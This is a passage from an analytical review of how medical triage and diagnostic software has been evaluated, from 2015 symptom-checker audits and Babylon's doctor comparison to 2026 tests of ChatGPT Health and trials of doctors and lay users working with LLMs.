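Schmieding and colleagues also reanalysed the 2015 data, which partly explains the poor score on self-care cases. Four of the 15 triage apps had never recommended self-care, and excluding them raises the score from 33% to 46%. One of the four, iTriage, had sent every patient to emergency care. An app that does this never misses an emergency, so a high score on emergencies means little unless the auditor also reports what the app advises for minor illnesses such as colds.

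Even when an app put the right disease first, it gave the wrong level of urgency 38% of the time in both years. Diagnosis seemed to improve, with the median app putting the right disease first in 46% of cases, up from 36%. But the vignettes had been public for five years, and developers may have tuned their apps on them, so contamination was a concern for audits even before LLMs. Hill and colleagues, who used partly new vignettes, found only 34%.

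The researchers also compared the apps with lay people who had judged the same vignettes without one. The median person recognised 73% of the emergencies, and the median app recognised 52%. Four of the 22 apps were better than the median person at deciding whether a case was an emergency, and five were better at deciding whether it needed professional care at all, but none was better at both.

### Babylon's claim to match doctors

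Babylon, a British company that offered online consultations, claimed in June 2018 that its program was about as accurate as doctors. Its evidence was *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018), written by its own staff and several outside doctors. The program was still an expert system, in which medical experts had decided which diseases, symptoms and risk factors to link and had estimated how often each disease causes each symptom. It chose its triage advice by weighing the probability of each disease against the harm that each recommendation could do. Fixed rules took over when a patient reported certain danger signs.

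Outside practitioners wrote 100 vignettes, each about a condition that Babylon's program covered. General practitioners (GPs), some of them Babylon employees, played the patients. Seven other GPs, hired for the experiment, each consulted on 47 to 78 vignettes, and the program handled all 100. The seven doctors had to choose their diagnoses from Babylon's list of conditions so that the judge would not recognise the program's answers.

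The last column below leaves out Doctor B, who saw the most cases and named the correct condition least often.

| | Babylon | Seven doctors (average) | Without Doctor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct condition on the list | 80.0% | 83.9% | 87.2% |
| Share of listed conditions that were correct | 44.4% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| Triage advice safe | 97.0% | 93.1% | 93.7% |
| Triage advice neither unsafe nor overcautious | 90.0% | 90.5% | 90.6% |
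| List "okay" or better, main judge | 83.0% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| List "okay" or better, first Babylon GP | 52.0% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| List "okay" or better, second Babylon GP | 53.0% | 71.1% | 74.4% |

Razzaki and colleagues called the program's lists comparable to the doctors' because the main judge's rating of them fell within the range of the seven doctors' ratings. Yet all three raters, including the two who worked for Babylon, approved of the program's lists less often than they approved of the doctors' lists on average. The safety claim is better supported, since it doesn't depend on Doctor B. But the program gave three unsafe recommendations in 100 consultations and the doctors gave 29 in 396, a difference that could be due to chance.

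Babylon also tested the program on practice questions for the exam that British GPs take to qualify. The program had the right condition in its top three for 13 of 15 written questions and 27 of 36 simulated consultations. Its combined score was 40 of 51, or 78%, compared with an average pass mark of 72%. With so few questions, chance could move the score by 11 points either way. The questions covered only diagnosis, and the researchers acknowledged that the result did not show the program could pass the full exam.

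In *Paper Review* (2018), the health informatics researcher Enrico Coiera objected that a trained person had translated each vignette into terms the program recognised. Some of that person's medical knowledge may have counted as the program's. Coiera also pointed out that the study had only one independent judge and no statistical testing. According to the reviewed paper's acknowledgements, that judge had also helped write the vignettes.

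Testing only conditions the program covered was a more basic flaw, because the doctors could not skip the conditions they were bad at. Babylon also tested its program on 30 of the 45 vignettes from the 2015 audit, leaving out those on children, skin conditions and tetanus. The program put the right condition first in 21 of the 30, or 70%, compared with 75% for three doctors. If the 15 missing vignettes count as failures, the program's score falls to 47%. INTERNIST-1's builders had excluded cases in the same way, but they were testing their program's reasoning and advised against using it in the clinic.

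Coiera exaggerated in comparing the test to scoring a program on its own training data. Babylon's researchers had kept the test vignettes separate from those they used in development, so the cases were new to the program even though the diseases were not.

Later in 2018, Coiera, Hamish Fraser and David Wong objected in a comment in *The Lancet* that doctors had entered the data, that there were few cases and that no lay people had used the program. The version tested in the 2018 study had not been released when the study appeared, so outsiders could not check the claim by running the same test. Babylon collapsed in 2023, and eMed bought its British business. The collapse was financial, so it doesn't settle whether the program was accurate.

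### Two emergencies behind the 52%

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, and researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of 30 scenarios, one with test results and one with only symptoms and history. They ran each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race (Black or white) and gender (man or woman), whether a friend or relative gave an opinion, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as poor insurance.

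Three of the researchers had assigned each case to one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. For half the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels as correct. In 33 of its 64 responses to the clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health under-triaged the case by advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

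Those 64 responses came from only two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The supplement by Ramaswamy and colleagues gives the results for each, along with four textbook emergencies that they tested separately:

| Emergencies under-triaged | With test results | Symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
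| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Tear in the aorta | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The 52% is the average of 88% for asthma and 16% for ketoacidosis. Over all six emergencies, the figure would be 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither number estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because the researchers didn't draw the scenarios from the emergencies people bring to it. They added the textbook cases during peer review, after a referee worried about the small number of emergencies. In the published referee reports on *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the same referee remarked that 960 runs are not 960 tests if the variations barely change the answers.

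The meningitis vignette described a patient with a headache, a fever and a stiff neck, much like the 61-year-old woman in the earlier example. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in every version of the vignette. But the vignette mentioned the stiff neck, which the woman's husband would have left out.

The asthma result is still worrying. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and one blood test suggested he was starting to breathe too weakly. ChatGPT Health mentioned this warning sign but then noted that he could still speak in full sentences, an explanation that would probably reassure a patient reading it.

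A friend's or relative's opinion affected ChatGPT Health's advice less than one might expect from the published odds ratio of 11.7. In borderline cases, the advice differed from the usual answer 3.3% of the time without such an opinion and 13.3% of the time with one. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5, and the published figure comes from a model that allows for differences between vignettes. Some of the opinions played symptoms down and others raised a false alarm. Of all 40 departures from the usual answer in borderline cases, 21 were towards less urgent care. In clear cases that needed care within two days or sooner, under-triage was slightly less common with an opinion than without one. A relative's reassurance may therefore change the advice in a borderline case, but the test gives no sign that it makes ChatGPT Health dismiss a clear emergency.

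The researchers also counted how often ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis line to patients who had suicidal thoughts. It appeared for only four of 14 vignettes. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave no laboratory results and in none of the 16 when it included normal results, which is good evidence that the banner was unreliable. Overall, the banner appeared in 17% of responses to patients who had mentioned a method and 20% of responses to the others. That small difference hardly supports the claim by the senior researcher, Girish Nadkarni, in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the alerts were inverted relative to risk.

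### Whether the answer format caused the errors

OpenAI's spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was a "misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT Health performs in the real world. According to Medical Economics, the company argued that the product works through conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The test's prompt ruled this out by telling ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask something first.

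Fraile Navarro, Sheng, Coiera and a fourth colleague examined this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). They first wrote their own version of the asthma case and gave it to five models. When the models had to answer by choosing a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs, GPT-5.2 in four and Gemini 3 Flash in six. When they could answer freely, all three recommended it every time. The other two models, both versions of Claude, recommended it every time in both formats.

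This looked like strong evidence that the letters caused the errors, but a second experiment complicated it. The researchers took the Mount Sinai vignettes, rewrote them in a patient's words without changing the facts, and tried different answer formats on six models. For the four emergency vignettes behind the 52%, they found:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
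| Original | Original format, with a letter | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's words | One letter only | 21% |

This time, free text made the models look worse. A typical reply about ketoacidosis told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't measure them. Two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also graded the replies by converting each one to a letter. Every answer they marked as under-triage was a C, which meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and the scale had no level for the same day. A physician who reviewed a sample thought this kind of advice was safe and did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once.

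In an earlier version of their paper, based only on the first experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued that natural conversation corrects the models' triage errors. They now say the evidence doesn't support this as a general claim. Their results show that the answer format can greatly raise or lower the score. The results don't show that the format caused ChatGPT Health's errors, because the product wasn't available in Australia and the researchers tested other models. The second experiment also used only the plain version of each vignette, not all 16 variations. ChatGPT Health had missed only one of the four emergency vignettes in their plain version.

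Real users can answer a chatbot's questions, which should help, but they also leave things out. The Australian group acknowledges that the missing experiment is a conversation with scripted answers, in which a chatbot can ask about the stiff neck before an auditor scores its advice.

### OpenEvidence and later chatbots

OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, did better on the same vignettes. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) report that 12.5% of its responses to emergencies under-triaged the patient, all of them in vignettes without test results. Opinions from friends and relatives made no measurable difference. It over-triaged 68% of the cases suited to home care, slightly more than ChatGPT Health's 65%.

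It also declined to choose a level in 65 of 960 responses. All 65 involved mild or routine cases without test results, so the refusals probably did little harm. But if an auditor assigned each refusal to one of the four levels, the score would depend on an arbitrary choice.

The comparison is useful because both products received the same cases, but it has the same weakness as the first test. OpenEvidence's lead on emergencies again depends on one asthma patient and one patient with ketoacidosis. Mahmud Omar and Eyal Klang worked on both studies, so the second is not an independent check of the vignettes or the answer key.

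Tests of newer models include more emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, from November 2026, covered questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight and Grok 4.1 eleven. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six LLMs chose the right triage level 89% of the time and recognised emergencies well. But half the cases were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%.

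Asking a chatbot how sure it is seems to be a poor safeguard. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 emergencies that chatbots under-triaged, and the chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23. They also did so in 96% of all responses, so the ratings could hardly have helped anyone spot the errors.

### Too much caution and too little

The older symptom checkers have a reputation for sending people to care too readily. That was true in 2015, but the apps had already lost much of their caution by 2020, before LLM chatbots were in wide use. The symptom checkers in this table are the ones that could recommend self-care:

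| | Emergencies under-triaged | Home-care cases over-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| 11 symptom checkers, 2015 | 21% | 54% |
| 17 symptom checkers, 2020 | 43% | 54% |
| ChatGPT Health, 2026 | 52% | 65% |
| OpenEvidence, 2026 | 12.5% | 68% |

The rows use different vignettes and scales, so only large differences between them are meaningful. None of the products was good at telling people to stay at home. But when ChatGPT Health was too cautious with home-care patients, it usually suggested an ordinary appointment and never sent them to the emergency department, whereas the 2015 apps recommended emergency care in 18% of home-care cases.

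Auditors sometimes summarize the direction of error as the ratio of over-triage to under-triage, but this ratio depends heavily on the mix of cases, so it is safer to report the two error rates separately. Across all the clear cases, ChatGPT Health over-triaged in 119 responses and under-triaged in 43, a ratio of 2.8 to 1. The apps tested in 2015 had the same ratio, even though ChatGPT Health missed a far larger share of emergencies, because only four of its 30 clear vignettes were emergencies, compared with a third of the vignettes in 2015.

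The right balance depends on how common emergencies are among users. Suppose 1,000 people consult an app, ten with an emergency and 990 with something they could treat at home. At the 2015 rates, the apps would miss two emergencies and send about 180 people to emergency care needlessly. At the 2020 rates, they would miss four and send about 30, which is two more missed emergencies and about 150 fewer needless trips. Most people would think that a bad trade if one of those two emergencies were meningitis, but crowded emergency departments also harm patients, and users may stop listening to an app that always tells them to seek emergency care.

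### What independence from the maker adds

Developers have run many of the best-known trials of medical programs themselves. Some took precautions. The MYCIN team had an outside physician choose the cases and specialists from other institutions judge the prescriptions, and the INTERNIST-1 team published an unflattering result. Babylon's study used outside vignette writers and a blinded judge, but the company still limited which diseases could appear, and blinding the judge cannot correct for cases left out of the test.

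Outsiders can include those cases. They can also give competing products the same test, as in 2015, and publish the results even if every product does badly. Isaac Kohane of Harvard, who had no part in the ChatGPT Health study, said in Mount Sinai's announcement that independent evaluation "should be routine, not optional". He has a strong case, because OpenAI released ChatGPT Health before any outsider had published a test of it.

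But researchers independent of a company also benefit from a striking result. Mount Sinai's announcement said that ChatGPT Health had missed more than half of the emergencies, but did not mention that there were two scenarios. It also said that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) had reported that number for health questions to ChatGPT as a whole, two days before ChatGPT Health launched. OpenAI told Medical Economics that only a limited number of users had access to the new product.

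Other researchers could put the 52% in context because the Mount Sinai team had released its vignettes and every response. Without that data, readers would have had only the headline figure, even though the test was independent. Similarly, Babylon's table of results for each doctor let Coiera recalculate the averages without Doctor B. Open data therefore helps readers check a result, whoever runs the test.

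Outside audits also go out of date quickly. The Mount Sinai team collected its ChatGPT Health responses on three days in January 2026 and plans to test later versions. Schmieding and colleagues proposed a shared repository of vignettes so that auditors could repeat their tests cheaply and often. It would need a steady supply of new cases, though, because published vignettes can end up in a chatbot's training data.

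## What happens when people use the tool

Auditors type in the cases themselves, so an audit cannot show what a doctor or patient would do with the advice. Most early tests of expert systems had the same limitation. In the 1990s researchers began to measure whether clinicians diagnosed better when they used a program themselves than when they worked without it.

### The oracle and the toolkit

Some of the pressure for change came from the people who built the programs. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that early developers had been too ambitious about what a diagnostic program should do, and that this was one reason so few doctors had accepted the programs. In the oracle model, the doctor enters everything known about the patient, then waits while the program works out a diagnosis.

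Miller later explained that this was wrong because few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard, so they rarely need a program to start again from the beginning. A doctor hesitating between two diseases wants help choosing between them. QMR therefore let the doctor propose a diagnosis, then listed the findings that diagnosis explained, the expected findings that were missing, and what to check next. The doctor could also name a disease the patient already had and get a list of signs of its complications.

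This changes what a tester has to measure. An oracle can be tested alone because it only gives an answer, but a toolkit's usefulness depends on which tool somebody chooses and how they interpret the result. The argument for the toolkit rested mainly on its builders' experience. Leaving the doctor in charge might make a program more acceptable, but the doctor can still ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

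### Answers gained and answers lost

In *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) measured how often each of these happened. They recruited equal numbers of faculty physicians, senior residents and fourth-year medical students, 216 people in all, at three medical centres that had not helped develop QMR or Iliad, the two programs tested. After training on one of the programs, each participant diagnosed nine of the 36 cases later used to compare DXplain with LLMs. For each case, they wrote an ordered list of possible diagnoses, consulted the program, and then wrote a second list.

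The correct diagnosis was on 39.5% of the lists before the consultation (764 of about 1,935) and 45.4% afterwards (879). Participants added the correct diagnosis in 232 cases (12.0%) but dropped it in 117 (6.0%), so the net gain was small.

A net gain of 115 could also have come from 115 gains and no losses, or from 515 gains and 400 losses. All three programs would have the same score, but the last would lead its users to abandon a correct diagnosis in a fifth of all cases. Gains and losses also require different fixes. A developer can increase gains by improving the suggestions or making users readier to accept them, but reducing losses requires making wrong suggestions less persuasive, which may well make right ones less persuasive too.

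The before-and-after design does not show how much of the change came from the programs. Everyone saw each case twice, and people who reconsider a hard case sometimes improve their answer without help. A control group that took a second look without a program would have measured this effect. Comparing the two programs gives a partial answer. Friedman and colleagues also scored the quality of each list. The improvement, as a multiple of the spread in scores, was 0.45 for QMR and 0.20 for Iliad. Both groups took a second look, so that alone cannot easily explain why QMR's users improved more.

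A study of QMR from the same year supports the idea that the program's output mattered. In *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999) gave 108 physicians written cases to diagnose with QMR. They sorted the cases by difficulty and by how good QMR's information was likely to be. The physicians did better when QMR's information was good, and were more likely to choose the correct diagnosis if QMR displayed it. They could also use a helpful suggestion that appeared among irrelevant ones. This makes the advice from the 1994 comparison of four programs, to use what is relevant and ignore the rest, seem more practical. But nobody diagnosed the cases without QMR, so some of the difference may have come from cases that were easier for both the physicians and the program.

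The timing of the suggestions may also matter. The participants in Friedman's study had already committed to a list when they received theirs. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, 297 general practitioners diagnosed nine simulated patients. Some saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions, some saw one only after giving a diagnosis, and some had no help. Early suggestions raised accuracy by six percentage points, while late ones made no clear difference. The estimates for early and late help overlap considerably, though (odds ratios of 1.31 and 1.10), so the trial is better evidence that early suggestions help than that late ones don't.

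### Doctors with LLMs

In the first well-known randomised trial of doctors using an LLM, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians up to six of the unpublished cases from 1994, with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored far higher.

A difference of two points among 50 doctors is weak evidence that GPT-4 was useless to them. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) reports that its trial was calculated to need 35 doctors per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as 16 points. A trial with 25 per group could easily miss a benefit of five or ten points.

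Later trials, several of which *AI Consilium* summarizes, have mostly found a benefit. In a second trial by Goh's group, on managing patients rather than diagnosing them, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial. A 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues also found that LLMs helped doctors on average for several kinds of diagnostic task, but results varied widely between studies, and there was a substantial risk that unfavourable ones had gone unpublished.

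The most informative of the recent trials used a newer model and realistic questions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, expanded in 2026) used 100 cases drawn from messages in which primary care doctors at Stanford had asked specialists for advice. In April 2026, 101 generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six of the cases, two with conventional resources and no AI, two with a chat window to GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked. Each doctor saw a case only once, so a second look could not inflate the results as it might have in 1999.

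Specialists had rated 4,249 possible actions across the cases, from clearly harmful to clearly necessary. A plan's score combined the share of its actions that were appropriate with the share of all appropriate actions that it included. A severe error counted 24 times as much as a mild one. Doctors scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that did not. Even with AI allowed, they scored lower than leading LLMs alone.

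One reason is that many doctors hardly used the model. They sent GPT-5.4 at least one message in 222 of the 404 responses for which AI was allowed, though some used other AI products instead. When they used it, they sent 1.8 messages on average, and those who sent more did no better. They also left out many appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctors had added all its suggestions to their plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors and GPT-5.4 as they had used it.

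That calculation probably overstates what doctors could gain. The scoring rewards completeness, and the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when a plan only implied it. Doctors may also have left out some actions deliberately, though the specialists disagreed with those choices. Even so, the trial shows that doctors can benefit from a strong model while ignoring much of what it offers.

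Doctors who actually used the AI scored higher than those who did not, and the gap was wider than the one between the randomised groups. This is much weaker evidence than the main result, because the doctors chose whether to use the AI. Those who used it may already have been more thorough, or may have had cases that suited it.

### The 1999 table again

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues went back to the before-and-after design and, like Friedman's group, reported gains and losses separately. They tested CORA, a program that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then has an LLM answer from what it finds and cite its sources. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries, all working in dermatology, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported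 it, and could change their own answer.

| | QMR or Iliad, 1999 (1,935 diagnoses) | CORA, 2026 (736 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 647 (33%) | 498 (68%) |
| Wrong before, right after | 232 (12%) | 110 (15%) |
| Right before, wrong after | 117 (6%) | 23 (3%) |
| Wrong before and after | 939 (49%) | 105 (14%) |

The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA produced almost five gains for every loss, compared with two for the older programs. Some of this improvement is surely real, but the tasks were very different. Choosing from printed options is easier than thinking of a diagnosis, and a good suggestion is easier to recognise when there are only a few possible answers. The researchers also used only questions for which CORA's search had found enough material, less than half of the original set.

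Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate CORA's effect from the effect of thinking again. All 110 gains came from the 171 answers where the doctor had been wrong and CORA was right. In the other 44 cases where the doctor had been wrong, CORA was also wrong, and nobody reached the right answer on a second attempt. This pattern suggests that a second look alone achieved little, although these may have been the hardest questions, and CORA's wrong answers may have discouraged the doctors from choosing the right ones.

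CORA's own answers were right for 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so a doctor who copied every one would have been right more often than the average doctor who used judgment. This is a problem for anyone who relies on doctors to catch a program's mistakes. A doctor who always copies will catch none of those mistakes, though, so the result doesn't make copying a good policy.

### When the advice is wrong

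To judge whether doctors rely on a program sensibly, a tester has to look at cases where they disagree with it. In such cases, doctors using CORA neither ignored it nor always followed it. They adopted its answer 64% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, and kept their own answer 65% of the time when it was wrong and they had been right.

Doctors followed CORA more often when they thought a citation supported its answer. When CORA was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they saw support and 34% of the time if they did not. When CORA was wrong, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These last numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so questions with a tempting wrong answer may also have had persuasive citations. Still, citations are supposed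 to help readers check advice, and here they often seem to have made wrong advice more convincing.

CORA's errors occurred naturally, so there were few of them to study. Other researchers have planted errors on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which built up trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly fell sharply:

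| Readers | Usual accuracy | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers lost almost half their accuracy. The tool was fictitious and involved no LLM, and a tool that was wrong 30% of the time would probably lose its users' trust after a while. But a more accurate tool could be more dangerous each time it fails, because its users would have more reason to stop checking.

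Other experiments had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below the unaided level. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which flawed LLM suggestions made doctors less accurate even though the doctors had been trained in AI literacy. This is discouraging because a warning or a short course is the cheapest safeguard a hospital could adopt.

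The harm from over-reliance depends on how often the program is wrong and how good the doctor is. Suppose a doctor gets 70 of 100 questions right unaided and responds to advice as CORA's users did on average, adopting 64% of useful corrections and giving up 35% of right answers when the program is wrong. Suppose also that the program is equally accurate on the questions the doctor gets right and the ones the doctor gets wrong. If the program is right 90% of the time, the doctor gains about 17 right answers and loses two or three. If it is right only half the time, the doctor gains about 10 and loses about 12. The doctor breaks even when the program is right about 56% of the time.

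For a specialist who gets 90 of 100 right, the break-even point rises to about 83%, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to lose. The real threshold will differ, since doctors and programs tend to fail on the same questions, and specialists are probably better at resisting bad advice. But this may help explain why, in the 2025 paper *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of diagnoses from LLMs helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased lists greatly reduced the benefit. The students in 1999 also gained more than the residents and faculty.

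### What people told the chatbot and what they took from it

Members of the public have much less knowledge to help them resist wrong advice or recognise good advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three groups each consulted a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

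When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action, with roughly 43% of all answers right. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

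The chatbots were not especially good at choosing the course of action in the first place, since alone they got it right only 56% of the time. The much larger gap for conditions is easier to explain, because Bean and colleagues searched the conversations and could see where the right answer disappeared:

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
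| The conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Scores averaged about 26 percentage points lower in conversation than with the full scenario, partly because users left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only some of the necessary information. Seven of those users added more later. The other nine did not, like the husband who never mentions his wife's stiff neck, although they had the whole scenario in writing.

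The models made mistakes of their own. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the chatbot advised someone in Britain to call both an incomplete US telephone number and the Australian emergency number.

At least another 34 points were lost after the chatbot had named a relevant condition. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. In users' final lists, 39% were relevant, so users chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. An auditor who read only the chatbot's side would miss this larger loss and count these conversations as successes. Asking better questions would solve only part of the problem, because the chatbot would also have to make clear which possibility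 mattered most and what to do about it.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants could have predicted the result. They picked 236 MedQA questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They then replaced the human participants with LLMs playing patients. These simulated users named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their scores on the ten scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. Simulated patients write clearly and read every reply to the end, so benchmarks that use them may miss the failures that matter most to the public.

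The trial has its own limits. The participants were not ill, and each was paid £2.25. Someone with a real headache might take more care over the conversation, or might be too frightened or unwell to manage it. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer ones ask more questions and may rank their suggestions more clearly. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better too.

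*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) only partly addresses this. It describes a trial of a newer chatbot, offered to 5,960 US adults through Google's health app. The trial compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions that guided people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the guided conversations as more comprehensive and equally safe, and people who had them more often felt prepared. But every group had a chatbot, and the main results cover conversation quality and how people felt afterwards, not whether they understood their condition correctly.

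### Whether the users are to blame

When people fail to benefit from a program that performs well on its own, its designers can conclude that the users need to change. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who studied the builders of medical programs at work, criticized this habit in "Blaming the User in Medical Informatics", an essay collected in *Studying Those Who Study Us* (Forsythe and Hess, 2002). *A scoping review of qualitative research in JAMIA* (Hussain, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2021) summarizes her argument that designers seldom visited workplaces or talked to users, and dismissed informal local knowledge as unscientific. They therefore relied on general beliefs about medical work that nothing in their routine would correct, and built "systems that users do not want to use".

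The criticism doesn't fit all the designers. Miller and Masarie blamed their own model of the program rather than the doctors. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, a chapter of the MYCIN book, cited some writers who thought the systems were inconvenient and did not meet doctors' needs, and others who thought doctors saw computers as a threat to their jobs and standing.

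The 1999 results provide a better defence of the doctors than either explanation. With QMR or Iliad, users gained about one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 difficult cases, and entering a single case could take half an hour or more. The benefit may not have been worth the time, so doctors who left such a program alone were not necessarily afraid of it or badly served by its screens. Forsythe blames how designers studied work, but users would still have lost some correct diagnoses even if QMR had been perfectly convenient.

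The trial with GPT-5.4 is harder to explain this way. A chat window takes seconds to use and the model was strong, but doctors still ignored many good suggestions, so their behaviour did limit the benefit. But Wu and colleagues treat this as a reason to improve the way doctors and AI work together, which is close to what Forsythe wanted. The Oxford trial supports the argument more strongly. We cannot expect ordinary people to know which symptoms matter, and a patient's failure to volunteer the right facts would not excuse a doctor who took a poor history.

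But asking users what they want is only a start. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), physicians were often sceptical of LLMs because they could not see the evidence for a diagnosis. CORA gave doctors that kind of evidence, and they became more willing to accept its answers, both right and wrong. A designer who gave doctors what they asked for would still have had to test them with wrong advice to discover this.

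Most doctors now use AI in some form, so designers who once blamed them for refusing it may now blame them for trusting it. Wu and colleagues note that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it. But the doctors who changed 15 right answers to CORA's wrong ones had reviewed its output, reading the cited passages one by one and judging that at least one supported the answer.

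## Trials in clinics and checks after release

In nearly all the experiments so far, doctors and lay people worked on written cases, so nobody's health depended on their answers. MYCIN's builders thought that a program should pass tests of its advice first and then prove itself with its real users. *The Problem of Evaluation* sets out their plan in nine steps:

1. Design the program and state what will count as success.
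2. Build a prototype that can handle a few cases.
3. Run informal test cases and correct the program.
4. Formally test the quality of its advice.
5. Formally test whether the intended users accept it.
6. Run it for an extended period in one real setting.
7. Study its usefulness on a large scale, among new users.
8. Adapt it for wide distribution.
9. Release it, with firm plans for maintaining and updating it.

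### The logic of the order

Each step rules out one explanation for a failure at the next. If doctors reject a program whose advice nobody has checked, they may dislike the terminal, or they may have noticed that the advice is bad. If the program has already done well at step 4, its builders can concentrate on its wording, the equipment and the time it takes. A program that does well at step 6 and badly at step 7 probably depended on something local, such as having its builders on site.

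Step 7 has two weaknesses. The chapter suggests measuring the program's efficiency, cost, acceptability and effect on the task, but does not mention patients' health. It also suggests comparing results before and after the program is introduced, which cannot separate the program's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time.

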